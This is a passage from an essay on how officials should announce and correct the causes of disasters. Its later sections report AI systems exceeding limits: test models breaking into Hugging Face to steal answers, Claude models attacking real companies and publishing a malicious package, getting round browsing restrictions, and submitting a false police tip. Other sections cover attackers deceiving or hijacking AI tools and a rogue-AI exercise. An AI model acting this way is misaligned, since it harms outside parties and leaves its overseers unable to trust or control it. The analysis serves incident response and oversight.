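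On 30 November L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the switch from copper to fibre. The next day the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians had tried to install the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and failed. He said the installer "ultimately forced it through" on 13 November despite a flaw in the fibre line, and that the router set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports both accounts. On 2 December Duffy told senators that L3Harris had monitored the network inadequately during the upgrade, according to Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

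The government blames the contractor's work and the contractor blames the equipment, as one would expect when the two may end up disputing who pays. Every revision so far has kept the claim that nobody attacked the network. Before it understood the fault, the FAA disabled a function on the routers where the trouble started and on more than 60 others, and paused further installations. Those precautions would have made sense under any of the explanations.

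### A real attack, in Minnesota

In July 2026, water operators in Minnesota knew within hours that they were dealing with an attack. Early on Monday 27 July, public works staff in the small city of Braham found a problem at their water plant. They concluded that hackers had got in when they learned that at least four other places had the same trouble. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, while residents drew on the water tower. In Plymouth, the attackers knocked out the controllers that track water levels, pressure and pumps, but the supply was unaffected. The attacks hit more than 30 municipal systems that Sunday and Monday. This account comes from the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

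Braham's staff had the kind of evidence that the November officials lacked. One controller could fail by accident, but the same failure could hardly happen by accident in five unconnected towns on one morning, unless a common supplier had sent out a bad update. Public statements could therefore call it an attack without qualification.

Statements about the attacker were more tentative. On 30 July several unnamed American officials told reporters that the intelligence agencies thought Iran was "likely" responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion. Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026) described the authorities as still trying to find the source. Tenable, a security firm working on the case, would not name a group, saying only that the pattern matched CyberAv3ngers, which the American government regards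 as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Washington Examiner's *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems* (2026). Iran's role was still unconfirmed three days later, when the FBI issued a nationwide warning covering attacks in seven states, according to Curl's *FBI Issues Nationwide Warning After Suspected Iranian Hackers Targeted Water Systems* (2026).

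Tenable's caution was sensible. The war, and federal warnings about Iranian attacks on these same devices, made Iran the obvious suspect. But the attackers had found controllers on the open internet that still had their default passwords, which Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos called "very low-hanging fruit". Anyone could have done the same, so the method was only weak evidence against Iran, and a hacker who wanted to frame Iran would have known what to copy. "Likely", which intelligence agencies use to mean 55 to 80 per cent, was probably about right, but that probability was far too low to justify a reprisal.

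Water operators did not need to wait for the answer before acting. On 30 July the federal cybersecurity agency urged them to disconnect the controllers from the internet as soon as possible and change the default passwords.

### What a retracted cause leaves behind

Premature wording would matter less if officials could take it back. The psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert tested whether corrections work this way in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). People in their experiment read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported that cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders had been stored in a closet near where the fire started. A later message corrected this, reporting that the closet had been empty.

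Readers generally remembered the correction, but they still mentioned the paint and gas when Johnson and Seifert asked them to explain details of the fire, such as why it had been so intense. Readers who got the correction almost at once did so about as often as readers who got it several messages later, so inferences made before the correction do not explain the effect. In a further experiment, readers who learned both that the closet was empty and that investigators had found signs of arson mentioned the paint and gas much less. The simplest interpretation is that people hold on to a discredited cause when the correction leaves them without another, as "the closet was empty" does.

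The finding has held up. Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers (2019) ran the procedure online, including in a larger, preregistered study of 323 people, and found the same lingering influence whether people typed their answers or picked from a list. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues (2012) reviewed the existing experiments in *Misinformation and Its Correction* and concluded that a bare retraction at best halves the number of references to the false claim.

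Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that false claims had a much smaller lasting effect after correction. On average, the views of people who had seen a false claim and its correction stayed slightly closer to the claim than those of people who had never seen it. Corrections worked worse when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, and when time had passed before the correction, conditions that fit a disaster quite well. They worked better when they came from the same source as the original claim.

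Some people keep believing the old cause because they don't believe the retraction, not because they failed to update a memory. Andrea O'Rear and Gabriel Radvansky (2020) found this in many readers. Such disbelief seems to matter more when a government corrects itself than in the experiments' warehouse stories. Someone who hears "it was not a bomb after all" from an official with a reason to calm people down may be reasonable to doubt it. Nobody in these experiments was frightened or angry, or suspected the experimenter of a cover-up, so the results could easily understate how hard it is to withdraw the word "terrorism".

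### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often avoid saying "we do not know" because they expect to look weak. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested that fear in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including a field experiment on the BBC News website and a replication with a national sample. Readers saw a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that it might be higher or lower.

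Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little. The drop came mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, while a numerical range barely reduced trust.

This only partly answers the official's question. A migration estimate can come with a range, but the cause of a blackout can't be "between an accident and an attack", so an official has to express the uncertainty in words or as a probability, and words were the format that reduced trust. People also don't use a migration figure to decide whether to send their children to school by train tomorrow, as they might use a statement about a possible attack. Van der Bles and colleagues do show that admitting uncertainty need not be ruinous, though many press officers seem to think it is.

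In a British experiment, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 adults an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that either sounded certain or stated the uncertainties, then gave them information that conflicted with it. Trust fell further among those who had read the certain version. If this carries over to disasters, a statement that admits uncertainty loses a little trust on the first day but preserves much more when the account changes. The sample was small and the announcement concerned a medical benefit, so the size of the effect after a plane crash is unknown.

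### Sandman's advice and the lawyers' advice

Sandman wrote for health agencies, and his main case is a patient with a strange rash who might have smallpox but probably has chicken pox. He calls this kind of suspected emergency the hardest to talk about, because either waiting or acting may be disastrous. He advises agencies to tell the public anyway, even when they have decided only to watch, because people who later discover that officials kept a warning sign to themselves will assume the worst.

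He wants officials to keep the worst case and the most likely case clearly separate, and to say how worried they are, when they expect more information, and what would persuade the agency that it was a false alarm. He also wants them to say in advance that they may turn out to be wrong in either direction, and to report the views of people inside the agency who disagree. He warns them not to hide behind uncertainty. If the crisis is more likely real than not, they should say so.

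Some of this advice conflicts with the NTSB's practice of releasing facts without speculation, and with the thresholds worked out earlier. I think the difference lies in what listeners can do with the information. People who hear that a rash may be smallpox can avoid the clinic or get vaccinated. They can do very little if they hear that a blackout may be the work of a hostile state, and that state may react to the accusation. Sandman's advice fits statements about danger ("there could be a second explosion, so stay away from the station") much better than statements about blame.

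He also unintentionally gives an example of the problem. To show that accident statistics mislead when someone acts on purpose, he cites the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, and writes that most experts think it was probably sabotage. Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary owned the plant, has long argued that it was sabotage. Indian investigators and many others blame poor maintenance and disabled safety systems, and the cause is still disputed.

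Lawyers give the opposite advice, and they have reason to. In American courts a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it, so a chief executive who says on the first evening that "our software failed" may have conceded the central point of a lawsuit before anyone has examined the software. An early accusation can also defame a contractor or taint a jury. If the victim blames a foreign army, it could help its insurer deny the claim. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Western governments attributed to Russia, insurers of the drug maker Merck refused to cover about $1.4 billion in losses, citing a clause that excluded acts of war. Merck won in the New Jersey courts, but only after years of litigation.

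The lawyers' arguments and the thresholds both support waiting to name a cause, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold facts. The time of the failure, the number of people affected and the steps now under way will all come out, and withholding them mainly lets someone else tell the story. American rules of evidence also stop plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, so fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to delay a repair or keep quiet about one.

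Hospitals provide the best evidence on what happens when institutions admit mistakes. The University of Michigan's health system began admitting its medical errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.8. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so the programme may explain only part of the decline. Still, the surge in lawsuits that lawyers feared did not happen. However, the health system had investigated the errors it admitted, which is very different from guessing at the cause of a disaster on the first night.

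Sandman concedes that an official will probably need lawyers' permission to call a bad decision a "tragic mistake". In the meantime, he suggests expressing regret ("I wish we had noticed") without saying whether anyone was at fault.

### How to correct a wrong cause

The experiments point to a short procedure. The official should name the earlier error, say what evidence changed and put the new cause where the old one was. Canada's defence minister could have used it in 2003, once the logs allowed:

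"On Thursday I said that trouble at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had caused the blackout. That was wrong. The plant was running normally, and I should have checked before I spoke. The first lines to fail were in northern Ohio. Engineers do not yet know why they failed."

The first sentence is worth keeping, although some press officers would cut it for fear of spreading the false claim again. In experiments, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2017) found that corrections worked better when they repeated the original claim than when they left it out. A listener who hears only about Ohio may not realise that Pennsylvania is off the list. The minister should also make the correction himself, given what Walter and Tukachinsky found about corrections from the original source, and preferably on the programmes where he made the mistake.

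Replacing the cause makes the correction effective, but it is also dangerous because the new cause may be wrong. Readers of the warehouse story would presumably have accepted a false report of arson as readily as a true one, since either would have explained the fire. An embarrassed government is under pressure to find another cause, and within hours of the 2003 blackout, lightning, a nuclear plant and Ontario had all been suggested. When investigators have no new cause, the official can give a smaller fact that they have established, such as where the failure began, and a date for the next announcement.

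Sandman advises officials to disclose their mistakes voluntarily during the emergency, when the public is too worried to dwell on them. He also advises warning their own staff first, because colleagues tend to feel betrayed by an admission that the public forgives. He recommends putting excuses in a subordinate clause, as in "Although the first reports from the site were confused, I should have waited," which gives listeners the information they need to be lenient.

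A correction also has to reach everyone who acted on the original statement. Spain's wrong accusation against ETA in 2004 had reached its ambassadors and the UN Security Council, and a press conference in Madrid doesn't reach all of those people. Whoever issues an attribution should keep a list of the governments, agencies and companies that received it, and telephone them before announcing the correction publicly.

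## Why the cause of an AI incident is harder to establish

An airliner crashes because of an attack or an accident, but when an AI system does harm there are at least five possible causes. An attacker may have used AI as a tool or hijacked someone else's AI system. A customer may have misused the system, or the software may have had an ordinary fault. The fifth possibility is that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, did something harmful that nobody had asked for. Plane crashes have no close equivalent to a program that can look for ways around obstacles.

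### Five causes that can look alike

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

Misuse can involve a single customer. Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, set off an explosion in a rented Tesla outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The chatbot only answered questions, so the police had one customer to investigate rather than a network of hackers. Misuse can also be careless, as when a trader tells an AI agent to buy at any price and leaves it unsupervised.

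An ordinary fault can look like a break-in. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other users' conversations, and its maker, OpenAI, traced the leak to a bug in an open-source library.

Nobody had asked for the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking problems, with their usual refusals reduced, and the models broke in to steal the answers.

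Officials need stronger evidence to name a cause when there are more possible causes. If an attack and an accident are the only possibilities and start out equally likely, evidence that is nine times as likely after an attack as after an accident raises the probability of an attack to 90 per cent. With five equally likely causes, the evidence has to be 36 times as likely under one cause as under each of the others to raise that cause to 90 per cent.

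### How hackers used Binance's own AI tools

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, with help from the company's own AI tools. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the main account, which is Binance's own.

The campaign began in June, when an engineer trying to download a popular AI coding tool got malicious software instead. Binance detected it and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September another engineer downloaded an assignment containing malicious code for what he thought was a job interview. Binance's security software missed it, and the hackers removed traces of how they had got in. From 20 October they used the second engineer's computer to take over two more. They reached the wallet tools by 29 October and sent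 out almost $400 million through Binance's own signing service, then $1.4 billion in bitcoin, then the rest in about 50 more transactions. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the money moved in about 20 minutes.

Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that these tools helped the hackers reach the wallet engineers' devices. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the compromised AI tooling was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI.

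An investigator who saw only the last stage would have found Binance's own software moving money with its employees' credentials. Either a dishonest employee or a malfunctioning tool could have caused that. The hackers then laundered the money through about 12,000 wallets, changing wallets every 25 seconds, which made the theft obvious because a bug would not have done that.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group within days, and North Korea denied it. The accusation is probably right. Binance says it had already stopped 57 North Korean attempts to break in during 2026, and fake job interviews are a well-known method of North Korean hackers. But security firms keep publishing the method, so another group could copy it.

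### Which records would show the cause

To tell the causes apart, investigators need records of the prompts (the instructions the system received), what the system did, the exact version of the model, and the account that was using it.

| Cause | What the records would show | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker using AI | Prompts that ask for an attack, often under a false pretext, from an account with a false identity | The developer, or only the attacker if the model ran on the attacker's machines |
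| Hijacked AI | Normal use, then instructions or altered software from outside | The system's owner, and sometimes the developer |
| A user's misuse | Harmful or reckless requests from a real customer's account | The developer, and the customer's own devices |
| An ordinary fault | A recent update or setting that produces the same error again | The developer or the operator |
| An act nobody asked for | A harmless or authorised task, followed by a step outside it | The developer or the operator |

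The victim's own logs cannot replace these. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the request because the logs were full of real attack commands. With another model, they reconstructed the timeline in hours and separated real damage from decoys. The logs showed what the intruder had done, but not what anyone had told it to do. Hugging Face considered whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely downloadable model. Both explanations assumed a human attacker and turned out to be wrong.

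Replaying an AI incident reveals less than retesting a faulty valve, because a model can act differently each time it gets the same instructions. Behaviour also differs between versions of a model. Anthropic rebuilt one of its own incidents as a test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. An investigator who tested the wrong version could easily conclude that the model would not have acted that way unprompted.

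### The developer holds the evidence and may be at fault

Hugging Face learned what had attacked it only because OpenAI disclosed it, and outsiders then had to ask OpenAI for the details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that one of their questions was how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report after a review by the company and external advisers, overseen by its own safety committee.

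When an AI model does harm, its developer normally keeps the logs and decides what to publish, although some governments now have reporting laws. The developer may review the incident honestly, but that would not be enough after a plane crash, when the NTSB takes custody of the wreckage and a manufacturer such as Boeing helps on the NTSB's terms. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection also relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators. It also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

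The evidence can disappear quickly. The agent that broke into Hugging Face worked from many short-lived sandboxes, computing environments that leave little behind when they close, and moved its control channel between public services. Developers have commonly deleted business customers' prompts after about 30 days, and some customers arrange for them to keep none. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on a rented machine, the only record may be lost when the rental ends. It is therefore urgent to ask a developer to preserve its logs, even when nobody suspects the developer of wrongdoing.

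### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Even complete records may not show why a model acted. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that everything they could reach was a simulation.

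In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards the answer that let them continue, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on its own statements. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

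Anthropic had the best evidence about the event, but its July statement named a cause too early. The company chose the more comfortable of two explanations, though it also had a good reason to hurry, which was to tell the public soon. Its search was also hurried, covering about 141,000 transcripts and missing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as severe, and gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to investigate.

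The incidents also do not fit into one row of the table. Without the error in the set-up, the models could not have reached the companies, but a more cautious model would have stopped once it reached them. "A configuration error" and "the AI went rogue" would both be partly true, so a spokesman could choose whichever suited his employer.

### A tip about an unsolved murder

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website suggesting that the sender might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

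The police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to a detective. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the police were angry that nobody had told them for months.

The tip did little harm because a spam filter discarded it, but nobody at the receiving end could tell what had sent it. A witness, a crank, a murderer trying to mislead detectives or a language model could have sent the same message. If the filter had let it through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, with no reason to call an AI company. If the model had belonged to one of Anthropic's customers, the prompt that explained the tip might have been deleted weeks before anyone asked for it.

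Whether anyone asked for this act is also debatable. Nobody told the model to deceive the police, but a program that tries out tasks on random pages will eventually reach a form with real consequences, so the people who designed the exercise share the responsibility.

Anthropic published the wider findings on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts the cases into four groups. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal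 Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That precaution made sense whether the fault lay in the models or in the tests.

Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, and it gave less detail for the same reason. Those are fair reasons, but without the names and details, outsiders cannot check the claim about impact.

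### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how officials might respond to a much worse incident with an unknown cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

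In the first of the exercise's two turns, a huge cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted the rest of the country, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories, for no known reason.

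In the first turn, the players wanted a different response for each possible attacker, and those responses conflicted. If China had done it, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread. It would be very hard to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help with computer networks. Fear of further attacks made the players more willing to act aggressively, although it gave them no evidence of who the attacker was.

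The players also listed no-regret measures: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating a data centre could disrupt hospitals and banks that depend on it, so it is a no-regret measure only if officials can identify the suspect ones. The players doubted that the government could do this. They wanted ways to shut down particular systems, and noted that the government would need help from the companies that make and run them.

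The players asked for better ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Many noted that most of the necessary expertise was in private companies, so the government might need a partnership with AI developers. Such a partnership is probably unavoidable, but one of those developers may have built the agent. All four groups also thought international cooperation was vital in the second turn, and wanted to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI before a crisis.

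Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public. They agreed that they needed a plan but disagreed about what it should ask people to do. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. A mistaken announcement that a rogue AI was loose could therefore lead people to attack machines that were working properly.

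The exercises are better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what they would do. There were only four runs, with 50 players in total, and RAND chose whom to invite. Seventeen players were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts, many with an interest in AI. Because the exercises belonged to a series about advanced AI, the players thought of a rogue agent much sooner than people in a real situation room would. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each response.

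The most important difference between the game and a real incident is that the game's cause was scripted. The players received a confirmed answer after a week, and nobody suffered for having guessed wrong. In a real incident, confirmation might never come, or it might come from a developer or a hostile government that the president did not believe.

### Blaming a state or blaming a machine

When officials have narrowed the suspects to a hostile state and an AI agent acting without instructions, wrongly blaming the state is usually worse than wrongly blaming the agent. It invites reprisals and alienates a government whose help may be needed to contain the agent. The agent's owner, whom nobody suspects, also has no reason to switch it off.

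Even a careful investigator could mistake an AI's action for a deliberate attack, because a state can be responsible for an action it did not intend. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on its tests of Mythos 5's hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. A foreign company that correctly traced one of those actions to a British government test might have wrongly concluded that Britain had attacked it.

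Calling a state's attack a malfunction does a different kind of harm. Investigators examine a model that did not cause the incident while the intruders keep their access, and other likely targets are not warned. This harm may be growing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of expert hackers has been the main limit on what states achieve with cyberattacks, and that AI agents will ease this shortage. A country that mistakes the first attack in a campaign for a malfunction could lose far more than a utility that misdiagnoses a failed pump.

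But officials can reduce this harm without accusing anyone. Cutting off the affected machines and replacing stolen passwords works against both a spy and a runaway AI agent, and a government can quietly put its forces on alert. It can also name the state later, when the logs arrive, so the case for a public statement that leaves the cause open is even stronger here than after a blackout.

If officials habitually blame malfunctions, attackers will learn to make their work look like one, just as Russian hackers used North Korean addresses to disguise an attack in 2018. A government caught in an intrusion could claim that its agent had escaped from a test, as OpenAI's really did. That claim can be checked, because a real escape leaves prompts, a model version and a record of the test. A government that makes the claim can reasonably be asked for those records, and should lose much of the benefit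 of the doubt if it refuses.

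## Disclosure rules an AI incident could borrow

After an air crash, the law specifies who takes the wreckage, who speaks publicly and when a first report is due. Laws on AI incidents mostly specify when a developer must notify a regulator. They leave the evidence with the developer, and none gives the public a right to an account of a particular incident.

### Four duties to report

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run a water supply or decide who gets a loan. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as lawmakers amended it in July. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the product regulator of the country where the incident happened. Serious incidents include a death, serious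 harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

The provider must report an incident once it has established a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone died, suspecting a link is enough. From learning of the incident, the provider has at most 15 days to decide whether there is a link and report it, or ten days if someone died and two if infrastructure was disrupted. Its first report may be incomplete. The provider then investigates the incident itself, much as if Boeing led the inquiry into a crash of one of its own aircraft.

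Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, which the July amendment did not change, according to the think tank FPF (2026). But the rules that make a system "high-risk" start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until December 2027, the duty applies to almost nothing. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. The European Commission is also late with its guidance on the article, which was due in August 2025. It published a draft that September, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

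The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, fills part of the gap. The AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful of these models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code gives companies that sign it two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough to require a report. Until the incident is over, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused. The Commission has been able to fine makers of these models since August 2026.

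California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill counted the 15 days from the incident, but DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) counts them from the incident's discovery. The two deadlines could be months apart, since Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false murder tip 81 days after the event. If there is an imminent risk of death or injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority.

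California's reporting period effectively begins once the cause is established. One kind of critical safety incident is a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, so a developer that does not yet know whether its model caused an injury can argue that it has not discovered an incident. The public may also submit reports, which, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, need little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. A victim could therefore report before the developer does.

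New York's RAISE Act comes closest to aviation's duty to report on suspicion. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from 1 January 2027 a developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred. If lives are at imminent risk, the developer must also tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

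| Rule | Longest deadline | What starts the clock | What the public is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | A likely link, or awareness of the incident; suspicion after a death | Nothing by right; authorities may issue warnings |
| EU code of practice | 15 days | Learning that the model was involved | Nothing about individual incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering an incident whose definition includes its cause | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
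| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Reasonable belief | A yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |

California's incident reports are closed to public records requests, although CalMatters (2025) notes that legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. Secrecy makes it easier for a company to report early and admit doubt. But an anonymized yearly summary can't correct a false account of a recent incident.

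The two state laws also set a very high threshold for harm. In New York, the main definitions require a death, an injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. OpenAI's agent injured nobody when it broke into Hugging Face, so a similar break-in would count only as deception of the developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Even the $6.3 billion theft from Binance might not count, because people directed it. Both laws could also be overturned. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a light national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

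### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House announced it late on 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the main difference is that the American version uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

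The U.S. and Chinese governments have published very little about how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), says the two sides also disagree over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security.

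Huxiu suggests that a near miss at sea prompted the agreement. It cites a CNN report from 18 September, based on four sources, that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Neither government has connected the episode to the channel, and Huxiu infers the link from the dates.

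The hotline would probably not have helped with the ship, because nobody knew there was an AI incident to report until the senior analyst looked again. It would be more useful if an agent escaped from a test in one country and broke into networks in the other. The country that ran the test could report the escape before the victim accused it of an attack. A country that had attacked deliberately would also have a motive to claim that an agent had escaped, so an alert needs to come with the test records. The two governments could agree now on which records to include.

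### Who speaks, and about what

A single official spokesperson works for AI incidents only if the role is limited to the cause, so that others can still issue warnings. The NTSB can speak for everyone after a crash because it controls the wreckage, but after an AI incident the victim, the developer and several regulators may each hold some of the logs. A government can still decide in advance who will speak about the cause of each kind of incident, such as the central bank for payments. If the same model is running at 300 other companies, its developer should be able to tell them immediately which version to switch off. For AI, the aviation exception for safety information has to cover customers and sometimes competitors.

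The rule that investigators and companies release only facts transfers well to AI incidents, and the NTSB's advice to manufacturers could apply with little change. A manufacturer may announce a design change, for example, if it does not present the change as a cause, but it may not describe how its equipment performed during the accident or suggest that the crew acted wrongly. An AI developer could similarly say how many customers use a model and that it has withdrawn one of the model's tools, but it should not say that the model followed its instructions or that the customer wrote a careless prompt.

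The NTSB's rule of thumb that a company may repeat what it could have said the day before the accident is too permissive for AI developers. They publish test results on how often their models misbehave, so a company could announce the day after a disaster that its model had refused 99 per cent of harmful requests. The figure might be correct, but the company would be using it to argue its innocence. Developers should also not treat a model's account of its own motives as a fact about the cause, as Anthropic found when it withdrew its July explanation.

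Officials should also avoid the phrase "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that researchers and governments define it so differently that some include any AI system that escapes human oversight, and others only one that people have no clear way of bringing back under control. They warn that vague definitions could lead to "crying wolf" over minor events. The phrase can also mean a skid in car safety. Officials could instead say "An AI agent changed settings that nobody had asked it to change", which is longer, but far fewer people will misunderstand it.

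Some facts would help attackers, such as the hidden instruction that hijacked an agent or the flaw that let it escape a test. Officials can publish what happened and which version was involved, and hold back the method until other users have had time to protect themselves. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Officials who hold something back should say so and give a date for releasing it. Otherwise people can interpret the silence as they like, as they could with India's crash investigators.

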